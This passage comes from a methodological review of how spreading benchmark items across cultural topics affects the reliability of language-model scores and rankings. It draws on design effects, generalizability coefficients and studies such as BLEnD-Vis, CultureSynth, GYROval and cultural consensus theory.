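| 6 | 100 | 0.86 | 9% | 0.92 | 3% |
| 12 | 50 | 0.89 | 6% | 0.92 | 3% |
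| 30 | 20 | 0.91 | 4% | 0.92 | 3% |

With the larger interaction, a one-topic test has a coefficient of only 0.63, and unlimited items would raise it only to 0.67. A test with 200 items spread evenly over two topics would also reach 0.67. The first few added topics help most. Going from one topic to six adds 0.23 to the coefficient, while going from 12 to 30 adds 0.02. At six topics, the interaction and the noise contribute equal error. Beyond that, the noise contributes more, so adding items helps more than adding topics.

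With the smaller interaction, one topic gives 0.88 and 12 topics give 0.92. A researcher with a good food test would then have little reason to write questions about eleven more subjects, at least for ranking models. Both cases have the same models, noise and number of items, so the benefit of breadth depends on the size of the interaction.

How much adding topics helps depends on the size of the interaction relative to the real differences between the models. If the models are close together, with $V_{\text{model}}$ at 0.0010 and the interaction at 0.0020, the coefficient rises from 0.30 with one topic to 0.67 with 12. This is probably the more relevant case, because people usually want to compare models that are close together.

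Researchers can't tell from a one-topic test which case applies, and the test will look reliable in both. Suppose the researcher with the larger interaction checks the food test by writing another 600 food questions. Both sets of scores reflect how much better or worse each model does on food in particular, so the interaction now counts as a lasting difference between models, and the two sets should correlate at about 0.95. That is the right figure for judging which model knows most about food, but the figure for judging which knows most about the culture is still 0.63.

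In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) shows the same problem with simulated data on language models that grade learners' English. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt agreed closely, with reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.94. The reliability coefficient was only 0.74 when other prompts and models counted as equally acceptable ways to grade. Using five runs instead of one raised it to 0.78, while spreading four runs over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88.

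Medical educators have long argued about the size of this interaction, which they call case specificity because a student who handles one case well may handle the next badly. *Script Concordance Tests*, a guide to writing one kind of medical exam, describes success on one problem as a poor predictor of success on another and recommends sampling situations broadly. Yet *Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination of medical students*, a study of a Korean exam, found that cases accounted for at most about 2% of the variance. It found that most of the variance came from the items within cases, and it recommends more items per case. Both recommendations can be right for their own exams, but neither exam's writers could have worked out which one to follow just from how varied medicine is.

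### How many independent items is a test worth?

Survey statisticians approach the problem differently. People who live on the same street tend to resemble each other, so interviewing 100 people on one street reveals less about a city than interviewing one person on each of 100 streets. The design effect expresses how much this clustering increases the variance of an average. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, credits the idea and this approximation to the statistician Leslie Kish:

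$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (n-1)\rho.$$

Here $n$ is the number of items per topic, and $\rho$, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variance that lies between topics. If $\rho$ is 0, knowing that a model got one food question right doesn't help predict whether it will get the next one right, once its overall accuracy is known. If $\rho$ is 1, the model gets all the food questions right or all of them wrong. The effective sample size is the total number of items divided by the design effect, and it is the number of independent items that would give an equally precise average.

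With 600 items again and $\rho$ at 0.05, a test with six topics of 100 items each has a design effect of 5.95, so it carries as much information as about 101 independent items. Spreading the 600 items over 60 topics of 10 lowers the design effect to 1.45 and raises the equivalent number of independent items to about 414.

If all 600 items are treated as independent, a model that scores 60% has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points. The design effect raises this to about 5 points with 60 topics and about 10 with six. Anglin found that intervals also need a correction when there are few clusters. With six topics, that correction widens the margin to about 12.5 points.

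As a topic gains items, its effective sample size approaches $1/\rho$ but never exceeds it. With $\rho$ at 0.05, each topic can be worth at most 20 independent items, so six topics can be worth at most 120, and 600 items already provide most of that. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports an extreme case in which language models judged each answer ten times, and the ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

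A value of 0.05 is only an illustration, but it is plausible. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most intraclass correlations in practice lie between 0.00 and 0.20. Much higher values occur when the items in a cluster are near-copies. *DiagnosticIQ*, a test of industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and $\rho$ is about 0.9. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) reports that the whole test therefore provides only as much information as about 130 independent questions, too few to separate its three leading models. A cultural test could have the same problem if its writers turned each custom into dozens of questions, even if the customs came from many topics.

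This form of the design effect applies to a single model's score. It can badly mislead when used to compare two models on the same items, because a topic that is hard for both doesn't affect the gap between their scores. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, points out that the plain correction adjusts such a comparison in the wrong direction. The solution is to subtract one model's result from the other's on each item and calculate $\rho$ from the differences.

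Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, did this for MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge with 12,032 items in 14 subjects. Among nine pairs of adjacent models in a top-ten ranking, the median $\rho$ was 0.0010 and the highest was 0.036. Even these small values can matter, because each subject has about 859 items. For the pair with the highest $\rho$, the design effect was 31.5. This raised the number of items needed to reliably detect their 6.6-point gap from 432 to 13,621, more than the test contains.

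In the invented example above, $\rho$ for the difference between two models is about 0.01 with the larger interaction, where breadth matters, and 0.001 with the smaller one, where it hardly does. Kotawala's median pair looks like the smaller-interaction case, and the most affected pair goes well beyond the larger-interaction case. Four of the nine pairs gave nearly identical patterns of right and wrong answers and showed almost no clustering. Academic subjects may differ from cultural ones, but the spread within a single leaderboard suggests that one value of $\rho$ won't fit every comparison.

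### Where the sampling picture fits badly

All these formulas assume that topics are drawn at random from the universe, but they rarely are. Madhusudan and colleagues chose catalogue headings that could support many questions, and other test writers prefer subjects with short answers that are easy to check. If models are better at such subjects, the scores will be too high, and adding more subjects of the same kind won't lower them. The coefficient describes how well results would carry over to other topics chosen in the same way, so it doesn't include this error.

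The formulas also count each topic label as a separate topic. If "food" is divided into breakfast, lunch and dinner, it counts as three topics, but a model that does well on one will probably do well on all three. Kotawala's results show how relabelling can make a test look more sensitive than it is. With the 14 original subjects as clusters, six of the nine gaps were too small for the test to detect dependably. After Kotawala split each subject arbitrarily in half to make 28 clusters, only five gaps were too small, although the answers were the same.

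If a test covers every topic a researcher wants to measure, its score doesn't have to generalize to other topics. This is true of a test with items from all eight areas of the Danish Culture Canon, if the researcher wants to know only how well models know those areas. Statisticians would call topic a "fixed" facet of this test. *A Test Can Have Multiple Reliabilities* contrasts fixed facets with random ones, such as an examiner's yearly draw of 40 questions from a pool of 1,000. *Dependability of preservice clinical teaching scores using Generalizability Theory* lists an intermediate kind, "finite random", which would suit a test that covers, say, 12 of the 18 topics on an agreed list.

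When topics are fixed, the interaction counts as part of what the test is meant to measure, so the coefficient rises. In the invented example with 12 topics, it rises from 0.89 to 0.93. In Brennan's writing example, fixing the prompts raises it from 0.74 to 0.88, but Brennan adds that the investigator then can't draw conclusions about any other prompts. A test writer can use the higher figure only if they limit their claim to the topics tested.

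A high coefficient shows that a similar test would rank the models similarly, but the ranking could still be wrong. Anand raised the coefficient on a summarization task from 0.71 to 0.96 by adding items and judges, but the rank correlation with human experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71. Similarly, a broad cultural test whose answers all came from young city-dwellers would consistently favour the models that know most about that group.

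According to the formula, spreading a fixed number of items over more topics never lowers the overall coefficient, because the noise term depends only on the total number of items. There can still be practical reasons not to spread items very thinly. *Script Concordance Tests* reports that exams with many cases and one question per case are too demanding for test takers, and that about three questions per case worked better. Language models don't get tired, but each new topic may require contributors who know about it.

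Spreading the same number of items over more topics makes the score for each topic less precise. If 600 items are split evenly across six topics, a model's score of 60% on one topic has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. With 60 topics, the margin is about 30 points. The 60-topic test is better for ranking models on the culture as a whole, but a developer could hardly use it to find out whether a model is weak on funerals or on food.

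## Do model scores and rankings change when the topics change?

Scores change a lot with the topics, sometimes by more than 20 points. Rankings change less than they seem to, because most tests ask so few questions on each topic that much of the apparent change is due to chance. The evidence on scores includes tests of factual knowledge, but the best evidence on rankings comes from a test of values.

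### Score levels on factual questions

In BLEnD-Vis, Tan and colleagues tested 12 models on the same facts in three multiple-choice formats, each with four options. The original format names a region and asks for the thing, such as a food. The reworded format names the thing and asks for the region. In the picture format, an image replaces the thing's name. Averaged over models and formats, accuracy by topic ranged from 52.9% on family to 68.2% on work life.

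| Topic | Original | Reworded | With a picture | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work life | 67.3% | 66.0% | 71.2% | 68.2% |
| Holidays and leisure | 56.2% | 55.2% | 71.4% | 60.9% |
| Sport | 55.3% | 52.0% | 71.3% | 59.6% |
| Food | 52.9% | 50.3% | 67.1% | 56.8% |
| Education | 45.9% | 44.6% | 70.7% | 53.7% |
| Family | 44.4% | 44.3% | 69.9% | 52.9% |

In the original format, scores differed by 23 points between the easiest and hardest topics, and by 22 points between the easiest and hardest regions, the United Kingdom and Ethiopia. Picking one topic at random would therefore affect the score about as much as picking one region at random.

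The 21,782 questions in each format all come from 313 templates, and work life and family probably have only about 30 templates each, so each topic has fewer independent questions than the total suggests. If template difficulty has a standard deviation of 20 points, an average over 30 templates has a standard error of less than 4 points. A gap of 23 points is then very unlikely to be due to chance, though the 1.5-point gap between education and family easily could be.

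The same figures show what happens to the score level as a test gets broader. Suppose the test writer had used only some of the six topics and given them equal weight. The possible average scores in the original format would have been:

| Number of topics | Lowest possible average | Highest possible average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 44.4% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 45.2% | 61.7% |
| 3 | 47.7% | 59.6% |
| 4 | 49.6% | 57.9% |
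| 5 | 50.9% | 55.5% |
| 6 | 53.7% | 53.7% |

Some of this narrowing is automatic, since a test with five of the six topics can't be very different from a test with all six. The last row is also correct only for these six topics, which leave out religion.

The uneven mix of topics in BLEnD-Vis barely changes the overall score. Almost a third of the questions are about food, but these are close to average in difficulty, so the overall score of 54.0% is only 0.3 points above the score with topics weighted equally. If work life had been overrepresented to the same degree, the score would have been several points higher.

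Gaps between topics also depend on how good the models are. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in the multiple-choice part of the competition run by Ousidhoum and colleagues scored 96.78%. Even if all its mistakes had been in one topic that made up a sixth of the questions, it would still have scored about 81% on that topic. The models in BLEnD-Vis are older, and the best of them, GPT-4o, scored 69.6% in the original format. Today's best models would probably show smaller gaps between topics on the same questions, though harder questions could widen the gaps again.

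### Why some topics are easier than others

Tan and colleagues suggest that topics differ in how specific, visually distinctive and ambiguous their answers are. They didn't test these explanations, but some of their results are relevant.

One likely cause is uneven coverage in the models' training text. The 12 models scored 74.4% on the United States and 46.8% on North Korea, averaged over the three formats, and Tan and colleagues attribute such differences to how much public text there is about each place. The same could be true of topics. People write a lot for outsiders about festivals, but probably much less about which relative looks after the children on a weekday.

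Mao, Tao and Wang (2025) give a similar explanation in *MindVote*, which tests knowledge of opinions rather than customs. They asked 15 models to predict how users of Reddit and Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, had voted in 3,918 online polls. The models did better on social issues and lifestyle than on technology and entertainment. Mao and colleagues think this is because discussion of the first two subjects is more like ordinary training text, while the other two are full of jargon and fast-changing slang.

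How votes are split within a topic may also affect scores. On their main measure, a forecaster who predicts an even split in every poll gets 0.70 out of 1. A model that always does this would therefore seem to do well on a topic where people happen to be evenly divided.

Scores also vary by topic because some answers are easier to guess. Al Ghussin and colleagues reproduce a question about which sport men in Ireland most like to watch, with baseball, basketball, cricket and football as the options. The answer is football, which would be a good guess even for a model that knows nothing about Ireland, because it is the right answer in so many other countries. A model could not guess the answer to a question about a local snack this way.

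The picture format shows how much the clues in a question can matter. Replacing the name of the thing with an image raised accuracy on family from 44% to 70% and shrank the gap between the easiest and hardest topics from 22 points to 4. The images didn't teach the models anything about families. But Tan and colleagues had told the image generator which region to depict, so clothes, furniture or buildings may give the region away whatever the topic. (Photographs seem to contain similar clues. On a sample of 100 facts, three models averaged 76% with photographs from the web and 75% with generated images.)

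A low score on family questions doesn't reliably show that models know little about family life, because those questions may contain fewer clues. A dish often has a name in the local language, which helps a model identify where it is from, but the mention of a grandmother doesn't point to any particular place.

### Rankings on factual questions

The BLEnD-Vis topic figures are averages over all 12 models, so they don't show whether the models' ranking changes from topic to topic. CultureSynth is more useful for this. Zhang and colleagues had a judge model compare the 14 models' written answers on the 12 subjects with those of a baseline model, Google's Gemma 2 27B. A model's net win rate is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost, so it runs from −100 to 100.

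This kind of score can't show which topics are hard, because most of a topic's difficulty cancels out against the baseline. The 14 models' average score was nearly the same for every subject, from −49 on literature to −44 on law.

The top and bottom of the ranking hardly change with the topic. A version of GPT-4o came first, with a net win rate of at least 71 on every subject, while the runner-up, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, averaged 36. Three of the smallest models averaged below −95. The judge was also a version of GPT-4o, but a Qwen judge also ranked the same two models highest.

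In the middle of the ranking, GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet were almost level overall, at 6.3 and 4.6. GPT-4o mini was ahead on eight subjects and Claude on four. GPT-4o mini led by 13 points on religion and Claude led by 15 on literature, so a test writer could have put either model ahead by testing only one of these subjects.

Much of this apparent evidence for breadth could be noise. Each subject has about 346 questions. If the difference between the two models on a single question has a standard deviation of about 1 (on a scale where a win is 1 and a loss is −1), chance alone would give their gap a standard deviation of about 5 points across subjects. The actual standard deviation is 7 points, or 5 without literature. Claude's lead on literature is probably real, but the other changes of order are about what one would expect if the gap between these two models did not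 depend on the subject.

Comparisons between cultures seem to depend more on the topic. On literature, GPT-4o mini had a net win rate of 20 in Chinese and −46 in Arabic. On religion, it had −20 in Chinese and 2 in Arabic. A test of literature alone would rank the two languages in the opposite order from a test of religion alone. With about 50 questions per subject in each language, the 22-point gap on religion could be due to chance, but the 66-point gap on literature is hard to explain that way.

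### GYROval: the same decisions in seven settings

Topics in a factual test usually differ in more than their subject. For example, the food questions may ask for names and the family questions for duties, and different people may have written the two sets. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) avoided most of these differences in *GYROval*, a test of values rather than knowledge, by building every topic to the same plan.

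The study gave 20 models 225 short scenarios, each with two defensible courses of action. About half of the scenarios set obedience against personal freedom, and the rest set religious tradition against a secular outlook. Both contrasts come from the Inglehart–Welzel map, which compares countries using the World Values Survey. A model's score, from 0 to 1, is the share of its choices at the "emancipative" or "secular" end. Neither end is correct, so a higher score isn't better.

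Each scenario has one of seven themes (arts, education, family, lifestyle, science, wellness or work), gives the model one of four roles, and concerns one of eight narrower values, such as equality or scepticism. Didenko and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write a scenario for each of the 224 combinations. An accidental duplicate brings the total to 225. The family scenarios therefore call for the same kinds of decision about the same values as the work scenarios.

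Scores still varied a lot by theme. The average across all models was 0.756 on family, 0.753 on wellness, 0.578 on work and 0.549 on science, a range of 0.207. Didenko and colleagues compare this with CDEval, an earlier values test with the same seven themes, in which GPT-4's scores varied between themes by 0.19 on one cultural dimension and 0.27 on another. They conclude that anyone quoting such a score should also report the mix of themes behind it.

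The figures for three of the models show how this affects comparisons. Each figure is the share of scenarios in which the model chose the second option, which is nearly always the emancipative or secular one. A-vibe is a model from the Russian company Avito.

| Theme | GPT-5 | Mistral Medium 3.1 | A-vibe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arts | 0.645 | 0.788 | 0.636 |
| Education | 0.404 | 0.844 | 0.562 |
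| Family | 0.785 | 0.845 | 0.562 |
| Lifestyle | 0.627 | 0.812 | 0.594 |
| Science | 0.409 | 0.656 | 0.562 |
| Wellness | 0.677 | 0.847 | 0.562 |
| Work | 0.525 | 0.667 | 0.562 |
| Average | 0.582 | 0.780 | 0.577 |

Mistral Medium scores higher than GPT-5 on all seven themes, so the choice of theme doesn't change their order. It does change the gap between them, which is 0.06 on family and 0.44 on education. A researcher who used only family scenarios would call the models similar and miss the large difference on education.

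GPT-5 and A-vibe have nearly the same average score, but their order changes with the topic. GPT-5 scores 0.22 higher than A-vibe on family and 0.16 lower on education. Among all 20 models, it ranks sixth on family and last on education.

A theme has only about 32 scenarios, so 0.06 is a difference of two scenarios and 0.44 is a difference of 14. The education gap is large enough that it probably reflects something about GPT-5. But 20 models and seven themes produce many gaps, and a few would be large by chance.

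### How much of the reshuffling is noise?

To summarise the agreement between all seven rankings, Didenko and colleagues use Kendall's W. The calculation starts by ranking the 20 models on each theme and adding up each model's seven ranks. If the themes agree perfectly, the top model has a total of 7 and the bottom model a total of 140. If the rankings are unrelated, the totals bunch together around 73.5. W measures how far apart the totals are. With $m$ themes, $n$ models and no ties,

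$$W = \frac{12\,S}{m^2(n^3-n)},$$

where $S$ is the sum of the squared distances between the models' totals and the average total. W is 1 for perfect agreement, and for unrelated rankings it averages $1/m$, or 0.14 with seven themes. Didenko and colleagues found 0.651 for the emancipative scenarios and 0.497 for the secular ones, both far above chance.

W also converts into the average rank correlation between pairs of themes, which is easier to interpret:

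$$\bar\rho = \frac{mW-1}{m-1}.$$

This gives about 0.592 for the emancipative scenarios and 0.413 for the secular ones. Taken alone, these correlations are fairly low. If the model rankings from two food tests correlated at only 0.413, there would be good reason to doubt both tests.

These figures need a baseline, however, because each theme has only 16 scenarios of each kind, and two sets of 16 would rank the models somewhat differently even if the theme had no effect. Didenko and colleagues estimated this baseline by randomly swapping scenarios between themes, always exchanging ones with the same role and the same narrower value. Across 800 shuffles, the average correlation was 0.685 for the emancipative scenarios and 0.436 for the secular ones. These averages are the ceilings, meaning the agreement to expect when themes don't matter.

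For the emancipative scenarios, the correlation is 0.408 below 1, and 0.315 of that gap would exist without any theme effect. For the secular scenarios, the gap is 0.587, of which 0.564 would exist anyway. Most of the apparent change in ranking therefore comes from having so few scenarios per theme. The secular result is compatible with themes having no effect on the ranking, but the emancipative result isn't, since only about 1% of the shuffles gave a correlation as low as the real one.

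This noise comes from the particular scenarios, which suit some models' leanings more than others', and not from models changing their answers. At the setting Didenko and colleagues used, a typical model repeated its answer about 99.5% of the time, so asking each question 30 times does almost nothing to reduce the noise.

The shuffles can also serve as an experiment on breadth, though Didenko and colleagues didn't intend them as one. Each real theme has 16 scenarios on one subject, while each shuffled theme has 16 scenarios that usually come from six or seven subjects. Since the number of scenarios is the same, the difference between the two correlations is the benefit of breadth. Breadth raised the correlation between tests from 0.592 to 0.685 for the emancipative scenarios and from 0.413 to 0.436 for the secular ones.

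These four figures are enough for a rough estimate of what would happen in longer tests, if the rank correlations behave like ordinary ones.

| Scenarios in each test | Emancipative, one theme | Emancipative, mixed themes | Secular, one theme | Secular, mixed themes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 (measured) | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 32 (estimated) | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| 100 (estimated) | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

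With only 16 scenarios, doubling the length of a one-theme test helps at least as much as mixing the themes. With 100, a lack of breadth is the bigger problem for the emancipative scenarios, because adding scenarios on one theme can never raise the correlation much above 0.8. For the secular scenarios that limit is about 0.9. The model-by-topic interaction is about a quarter as large as the lasting differences between models on the emancipative scale and about a tenth as large on the secular scale, compared with a half and a twentieth in the two cases of the invented 600-item example.

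These rankings may look more stable than they are. Didenko and colleagues always showed each scenario's two options in the same order, and the emancipative or secular option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where a simple check could identify it. A model that tends to choose the second option would therefore score high on every theme, and its ranking would look consistent across themes. A pilot study found no substantial effect of option order, but the records of its size and the models it tested are missing.

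The mix of models also matters, because the choice of theme affects rankings most when models have similar scores. Averages for the 20 models ran from 0.551 to 0.839, and models that far apart are easy to rank. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first on six of the seven themes and second on the other. When Didenko and colleagues kept only 11 models with closer scores, the correlation between themes fell from 86% of its ceiling to 82% for the emancipative scenarios and from 95% to 74% for the secular ones.

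### Theme compared with role, language and temperature

Didenko and colleagues ran the same analysis on three other changes. They varied the model's role by having it give advice, act as an agent, choose on someone's behalf or judge what someone else did. They gave 11 of the models a Russian translation of the scenarios. They also tested the same 11 at a different temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is.

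| What changes | Change in score level | Rank correlation and ceiling, emancipative | Rank correlation and ceiling, secular |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature | No significant change | 0.966 of 1.000 | 0.989 of 1.000 |
| Language | 0.029 and 0.036 on average | 0.901 of 1.000 | 0.791 of 1.000 |
| Theme | 0.207 between extremes | 0.592 of 0.685 | 0.413 of 0.436 |
| Role | 0.224 between extremes | 0.653 of 0.798 | 0.347 of 0.559 |

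The correlations for language and temperature have a ceiling of 1 because the models faced the same scenarios both times. Relative to the ceilings, changing the theme affects the ranking about as much as translating the whole test into Russian, though without the ceilings it would appear to matter far more. Theme changes the ranking slightly more than language does for the emancipative scenarios and less for the secular ones, but on the smaller set of 11 models it changes the ranking more for both.

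The model's role had the largest effect on both scores and rankings. Models chose the emancipative or secular option 80% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour and 57% of the time when acting for a user. Some models hardly changed between roles, while A-vibe's secular score moved by half the scale. A values test that covers seven subjects but always asks for advice therefore leaves out differences in role, which matter at least as much as topic. It is less clear whether this is also true of factual knowledge, because the correct answer to a question such as what time Greeks eat dinner shouldn't depend on the model's role.

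The changes in level are not strictly comparable, because the theme and role figures are differences between the most extreme of seven themes or four roles, while the language figure is an average shift between two versions. Even so, a difference of 0.2 is much larger than one of 0.03.

### The case that topics don't mark separate abilities

If one general ability explained models' scores on every subject, covering more subjects would change their rankings little. Topic labels would then serve only to organize the questions.

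Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, looked for such a general ability in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert academic knowledge. The exam sorts its questions into eight subject areas, much as cultural tests do, though it isn't a cultural test itself. They fitted a statistical model to 29 language models' answers to 428 multiple-choice questions. It gives each language model a single ability, and each question its own difficulty and its own power to separate strong models from weak ones.

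Sharma and colleagues found almost no sign that subjects such as chemistry are separate abilities. If chemistry were one, models that got one chemistry question right should tend to get others right more often than their general ability predicts. Subject labels explained 3.5% of the variation in the main patterns of right and wrong answers, compared with 3.1% by chance in simulated data with only one ability. Once they had removed the effect of general ability, answers to questions within a subject were barely more alike than answers to questions from different subjects.

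A null result from 29 models could mean that the study was too small. Sharma and colleagues checked this by simulating models with separate abilities in different subjects. Their most sensitive method detected the separation 79% of the time when the abilities were correlated at 0.8, but only about a third of the time at 0.9. So the study makes clearly distinct abilities unlikely, but can't rule out slightly distinct ones.

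One of their results, however, suggests that model rankings do change with the subject. They ranked the models by accuracy in each subject and correlated the rankings. The median correlation was 0.43, while simulations that assumed a single ability averaged 0.68. Fewer than 1% of the simulations gave a correlation as low as 0.43. The simulated average is the same kind of ceiling as in GYROval, and here the real correlation was well below it.

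These findings are not fully consistent. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the subjects aren't separate abilities, but that individual models do somewhat better or worse from subject to subject. This variation matters more for judging whether a narrow test ranks models correctly, because it can change a ranking even if it is too irregular to be treated as a separate "chemistry ability", for example.

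Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed a large set of public leaderboard results and argues that this general ability, the dominant factor behind benchmark scores, is mostly a stand-in for model size. Bigger models do better at nearly everything. When Kearns accounted for size separately, the factor disappeared and the results fitted a more detailed set of capabilities better.

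If Kearns is right, the strength of the general factor depends on which models a study includes. The 14 models in CultureSynth range from half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to at least 72 billion. Across that range, the large models will outrank the tiny ones on almost any topic, so the rankings will look similar across all 12 subjects. That similarity is little help in choosing between GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The smaller set of models in GYROval fits this pattern, since rankings were less similar across themes when the models were closer together.

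Short versions of benchmarks don't necessarily add support for a general factor. Sharma and colleagues mention tinyBenchmarks, which uses the same family of statistical models to evaluate language models on small subsets of MMLU, a test of 57 academic subjects. If a small subset gives nearly the full result, most of the questions were redundant, but most of the subjects may still be needed. Showing that a narrow test is enough would require removing most of the subjects, rather than most of the questions from every subject.

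A broad test of culture can't have both a very stable overall ranking of models and topics that each add something new to that ranking. If the models rank in much the same order on every topic, the overall ranking is stable, but the extra topics add little to it. The extra topics add a lot when the order differs between them, but the overall ranking then depends on which topics are in the test and how much each one counts.

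The evidence lacks a direct comparison between narrow and broad tests of factual knowledge of the same length. BLEnD-Vis and CultureSynth both report results by topic, but neither compares, say, 300 questions about religion with 300 questions spread over 12 subjects. The shuffled scenarios in GYROval come closest, but they concern values. Results for facts could well differ, since a preference for personal freedom may carry over from family to work more easily than knowledge does.

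## Does a result on one subject predict how a model handles the rest of a culture?

For values and opinions, a good result on one subject is a poor predictor of results on others, although differences in how survey questions are asked exaggerate the gaps between subjects. The more limited evidence on factual knowledge suggests that a single subject can reveal a large difference between two cultures, but not a small one.

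### From some values to others

Researchers often treat a model's alignment with a culture on a few issues as a sign of its alignment on the rest. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell call this the extrapolability assumption and tested it in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They used a values survey based on the work of the psychologist Geert Hofstede, so the experiment covered preferences rather than facts or customs. The survey's 24 questions give each country a score on six dimensions: power distance (how far people accept unequal power), individualism, masculinity, uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence.

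The experiment had five steps:

1. Khan and colleagues took 65 countries with complete human data and divided them at random among five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model got 13 countries.
2. Each model answered the survey as a typical person from each of its countries.
3. A standard clustering method, K-means, sorted the 65 countries into groups with similar scores on all six dimensions. This sorting was the reference.
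4. The researchers repeated the sorting with every smaller set of dimensions, from each one alone to each set of five.
5. They measured how well each of these sortings agreed with the reference, then did the same with human survey data.

To measure agreement, they used the adjusted Rand index, which works on pairs. The 65 countries form 2,080 pairs, and two sortings agree on a pair if both put the two countries together or both keep them apart. Much of this agreement comes from chance. Two random sortings into five equal groups, for example, would agree on about 70% of the pairs. The index removes the chance part:

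$$\text{ARI} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}.$$

Identical sortings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. In the five-group example, an index of 0.8 would mean that the two sortings agree on about 94% of the pairs.

Sortings based on only a few dimensions matched the reference little better than chance, but the index rose above 0.8 when most of the dimensions were included. The pattern was similar in the human data, with slightly lower agreement. Khan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from a few dimensions is unreliable.

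The rise in agreement is weak evidence about whether some dimensions predict the others, because each set of dimensions is part of the reference it is compared with. K-means groups countries by the squared distance between their scores. Even if the six dimensions were completely unrelated and equally spread out, the correlation between the squared distance on $k$ of them and the squared distance on all six would be $\sqrt{k/6}$.

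| Dimensions used | Correlation with all six | Correlation with those left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0 |

Five dimensions can therefore reproduce the reference well without predicting anything about the sixth. A cleaner test would sort the countries on three dimensions and compare the result with a sorting on the other three, and there are ten ways to split the six dimensions like this.

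The poor agreement with few dimensions is more informative. One dimension is a sixth of the reference, so it should agree with the reference slightly more than chance even if it is unrelated to the other five. A result close to chance therefore suggests that the dimensions have little in common. But K-means can also produce unstable groups when there are no clear gaps between countries, which would lower the agreement.

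A more basic problem is that the experiment tests whether countries that are similar in some values are similar in others, which doesn't measure alignment. A model that reproduced the human answers for every country exactly would be perfectly aligned on all six dimensions, yet its sortings would follow the human curve and agree poorly with the reference when they used few dimensions. Testing the assumption would require measuring the gap between a model's answers and people's on each dimension, then checking whether countries with a small gap on one dimension also have small gaps on the rest.

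Using a different model for each group of countries could explain why the models' sortings agreed slightly better than the human ones. If one model gave extreme answers for all 13 of its countries, those countries might end up together whichever dimensions the sorting used.

The experiment is still a good reason not to infer a country's whole set of values from one or two dimensions, but it is less relevant to factual topics. Hofstede's framework has six separate dimensions because a country can score high on one and low on another. In contrast, how well a model knows a country's food and how well it knows its family customs may both depend on how much people have written about that country.

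### Consensus answers on twelve subjects

Pothugunta and Lalor compared models with people more directly, using cultural consensus theory. Anthropologists developed the theory for cases where they don't know the right answers to their questions or which informants are well informed. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, showed how to estimate both from the pattern of agreement. In their example, tennis players mostly give the same answers to questions about the game because they know them, while people who don't play guess and disagree.

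In the original model, informant $i$ knows any given answer with probability $D_i$ and otherwise guesses among $L$ options. Two informants agree if they both know the answer, and otherwise agree by luck one time in $L$:

$$P(\text{agree}) = D_iD_j + \frac{1 - D_iD_j}{L}.$$

After a correction for lucky guesses, the agreement between two people is the product of how much each knows, $D_iD_j$. Three people give three such products, which is enough to work out each person's value. If the corrected agreement is 0.72 between Ann and Ben, 0.45 between Ann and Carla, and 0.40 between Ben and Carla, then Ann's value is $\sqrt{0.72 \times 0.45 / 0.40} = 0.9$, Ben's is 0.8 and Carla's is 0.5. The researcher can then estimate the right answers by giving Ann's answers the most weight. Romney and colleagues report good results in familiar subjects with as few as four informants.

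The method requires questions from one coherent subject, so that people who do better on some of the questions also do better on the others. Romney and colleagues expect tennis experts to do consistently well on questions about tennis, but their theory doesn't predict how those experts would do on questions about cooking. They point out that no one person can hold all of a culture's knowledge, and that people divide it among themselves. Language models are trained on text about nearly everything and may be less specialised than people, but this needs to be tested subject by subject.

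Pothugunta and Lalor applied a version of the method to 146 questions from the World Values Survey, so their results are about values and opinions. They put the questions to ten models with six different prompts, which gave 60 sets of answers for each of ten countries. They treated these as 60 respondents and estimated one consensus for the models and another for the people surveyed:

1. They calculated how strongly each pair of respondents' answers correlated.
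2. They found the single pattern that explained most of this agreement and scored each respondent on how closely they followed it.
3. They averaged the answers to each question, giving more weight to respondents with higher scores.
4. They rounded the models' average and the human average to the nearest answer option and counted how often the two matched.

The "more diverse" countries below are Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and the United States, and the "less diverse" ones are Armenia, Germany, Greece, Japan and the Netherlands.

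| Subject | Matches, more diverse | Matches, less diverse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Religious values | 100.0% | 80.0% |
| Corruption | 80.0% | 88.0% |
| Security | 77.1% | 37.1% |
| Social values and stereotypes | 60.8% | 63.0% |
| Political participation | 49.0% | 40.5% |
| Happiness and well-being | 44.0% | 36.0% |
| Trust and membership of organisations | 39.8% | 53.9% |
| Science and technology | 36.0% | 48.0% |
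| Ethical values | 33.7% | 49.5% |
| Economic values | 28.0% | 32.0% |
| Migration | 25.0% | 65.0% |
| Political culture | 23.8% | 48.7% |

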